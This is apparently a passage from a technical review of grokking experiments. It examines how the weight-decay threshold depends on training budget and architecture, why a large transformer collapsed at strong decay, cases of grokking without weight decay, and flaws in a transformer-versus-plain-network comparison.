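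The predicted threshold also depends on the run used to estimate c. When Verma fitted the first 5,000 epochs of five runs with different seeds, the predicted thresholds were 0.0120, 0.0125, 0.0128, 0.0268 and 0.0284. The last two are outside the measured interval. When he fitted all 20,000 epochs, three of the five predictions were outside it, because some models lost their ability to generalise late in training, which distorted the norm curve. All five runs used λ = 1, more than 60 times the threshold the formula is meant to predict.

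For the second sweep, with T = 10,000, the formula gives 0.025, about three times the measured 0.0077. It therefore matches only the first of the two sweeps.

The rule that λc is proportional to 1/T may not hold for every model either. Song and Ye measured generalisation times in their two-layer transformers at p = 113, with five values of λ from 0.01 to 1 and five seeds. Across the twelve widths where every run finished, the time was typically proportional to λ^(−0.51) (95% interval for the exponent −0.56 to −0.47), so ten times as much decay made generalisation only about 3.2 times as fast.

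In a simpler two-layer network that learned subtraction, they found that the exponent depends on the architecture. It was −0.94 without normalisation, close to the delay law's exponent, and −0.45 with normalisation throughout. They suggest that normalisation may also explain the weaker dependence in their transformers, but they haven't tested this by removing it from those models.

These exponents matter for the budget. If time is proportional to λ^(−m), the threshold is proportional to T^(−1/m), ignoring the time needed to memorise:

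| Model | m | Change in λc when the budget doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Delay law | 1 | Falls to 50% |
| Simple network without normalisation | 0.94 | Falls to 48% |
| Transformers | 0.51 | Falls to 26% |
| Simple network with full normalisation | 0.45 | Falls to 22% |

The ratio between two architectures' thresholds can therefore change with the budget, and so can which threshold is higher. An experimenter should report the threshold λc at several budgets.

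Verma also fitted a different formula to his main sweep, in which the time to grok is proportional to (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757). This time becomes infinite at λ = 0.0158, so under this formula a model would never grok at or below that value, however long it trained. This conflicts with his other formula, in which a longer budget always lowers the threshold. The second sweep supports the other formula, at least on this point, because the small transformer grokked in about half of its runs near λ = 0.0077 and in seven of 40 at λ = 0.003.

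Giving each run as long as it is likely to need would reduce the effect of the budget. Truong and colleagues describe a method that predicts the remaining delay before grokking, once the network has just memorised its training set. Its average error was 34.6% over 60 seeds. An experimenter could stop a run at, say, three times its predicted delay, though the method would first need testing in each architecture.

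### The 85-million-parameter transformer that collapses at λ = 1

The strongest weight decay a model can tolerate also differs between models. Verma trained transformers with 0.82, 19 and 85 million parameters at weight decays of λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, with ten seeds per combination. At λ = 1, the smallest model grokked reliably, but the largest had collapsed by epoch 3,000.

The collapse shows that a weight decay that works well for one transformer can fail for another, but it doesn't show which difference between them is responsible. The small model has 4 layers, 8 heads and width 128, and the large one has 12 layers, 12 heads and width 768. Each head is also larger, with 64 dimensions instead of 16.

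Width alone is an unlikely cause, because nearly all of Song and Ye's two-layer transformers, including very wide ones, generalised at the same λ and η. Depth is therefore more likely, especially since strong decay can stop deep plain networks from learning. But the comparison isn't exact, because Song and Ye's models had a single head and learned division.

The learning rate could also be the problem. Verma used η = 0.001 for every size, while a common recipe divides it by six for a model six times as wide. By the earlier calculation for a square weight matrix, the first gradient step is about 2.0% of the matrix's norm at width 128 and 4.8% at width 768. The large model may have become unstable mainly because its steps were too large, with weight decay playing only a small part.

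An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by training the large model with η = 0.0002 and λ = 5. The weights would still shrink by 0.1% per step, but the gradient steps would be five times smaller. The model should learn if large gradient steps caused the collapse, and collapse again if decay was too strong for the gradient to counteract.

Other models have different upper limits on weight decay. In Manir and Rupa's experiments, a one-layer transformer of width 512 still grokked at λ = 5. Ootani's much smaller transformer, trained with a higher learning rate, usually grokked at λ = 0.1 but never at λ = 1. The upper limit therefore doesn't simply rise or fall with parameter count across these studies, which also differ in task and training settings.

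### Grokking without weight decay in some transformers

Song and Ye found transformers that grokked without weight decay, whereas a threshold λc would imply that a model needs at least some. They varied the weight decay λ from 0 to 3 for six primes, with five seeds per setting and up to 5,000 epochs. For each prime and value of λ, they looked for the model size at which consistent grokking begins and the size at which the memorisation and generalisation times cross.

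They could locate both in only 19 of the 42 combinations:

| λ | Primes with both sizes located | Typical onset relative to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 6 | 74% fewer parameters |
| 0.01 | 3 of 6 | 78% fewer |
| 0.03 | 4 of 6 | 66% fewer |
| 0.1 | 3 of 6 | 63% fewer |
| 0.3 | 6 of 6 | 60% fewer |
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 30% fewer |
| 3 | 0 of 6 | – |

For two primes, there was a model size at which every run generalised after a delay even without weight decay (λ = 0), so those models have no minimum weight decay to measure. But all of these models used a dropout of 0.2, which is also regularisation, while Verma used none. The lack of dropout could be one reason his transformers rarely grokked at the weakest decays.

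The other examples of grokking without weight decay need similar qualifications. In *When Data Falls Short*, the networks that grokked without decay were students, trained to imitate a teacher network that had already grokked. The teacher's outputs may have helped them learn the general rule.

The counts in the table don't show how often models grokked at each weight decay. As in the depth experiment, the onset is harder to locate with fewer seeds, so the zero at λ = 3 doesn't mean no model grokked there.

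The sweep also tests whether the race between memorising and generalising can account for the effect of weight decay. If it can, changing λ should move the crossing and the onset together. The two were correlated across the 19 combinations (rank correlation 0.81), but the crossing came at a much larger model size than the onset when decay was weak, and closer to it when decay was strong. Adding the crossing to a regression on the prime and the decay did not detectably improve it (p = 0.504), whereas adding the prime and the decay to a regression on the crossing improved it (p = 0.003).

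In the main experiment at λ = 1, by contrast, the crossing had improved on the prime alone. So the race may explain why width matters at a fixed decay, but it doesn't fully explain what happens when the decay changes. The 19 combinations, spread unevenly over six decay values, are too few to rule out a small contribution from the crossing.

### Similar delays with different optimisers

Manir and Rupa report that a transformer and a plain network grok after almost the same delay, which might seem to support the claim that architecture matters little. On a fifth of the addition table, the delay averaged 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the plain network, a ratio of 1.11. All five runs of each network grokked.

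They describe the settings as matched, but each network had its own:

| | Transformer | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 4 |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum 0.9 |
| Learning rate η | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay λ | 1 | 0.0005 |

The transformer's λ is 2,000 times that of the plain network. Their weights shrink at closer rates than this suggests, because the plain network has a higher learning rate and its momentum makes the effective step about ten times as large. Decay alone would shrink the weights with a time constant of 1,000 steps in the transformer and about 6,700 in the plain network. The transformer's delay therefore lasted about 51 time constants and the plain network's about 7.

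The ratio of 1.11 also depends on which values of λ were chosen. In the separate decay sweeps, each network grokked in all three runs at several values of λ. Depending on which of these values is used for each network, the transformer's average delay ranges from about a ninth of the plain network's to eight times as long.

Manir and Rupa later replaced the ratio of 1.11 with 1.90, which compares the two networks at the decay that worked best for each, so it doesn't hold decay fixed either. The transformer's delays had a standard deviation of 38,745 steps over five runs, so the 24,000-step difference between the networks' average delays could easily be due to chance. On multiplication, again with each network at its best decay, the ratio was 1.42.

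These results show that both architectures can reach similar delays after tuning, but not how changing the architecture affects grokking at a fixed weight decay.

Giving both networks in Manir and Rupa's comparison the same λ would not make it fair if they kept their different optimisers. Truong and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent failed completely at settings where AdamW reliably grokked. A fair version would train both networks with AdamW on the same fifth of the table, at several shared values of η and λ.
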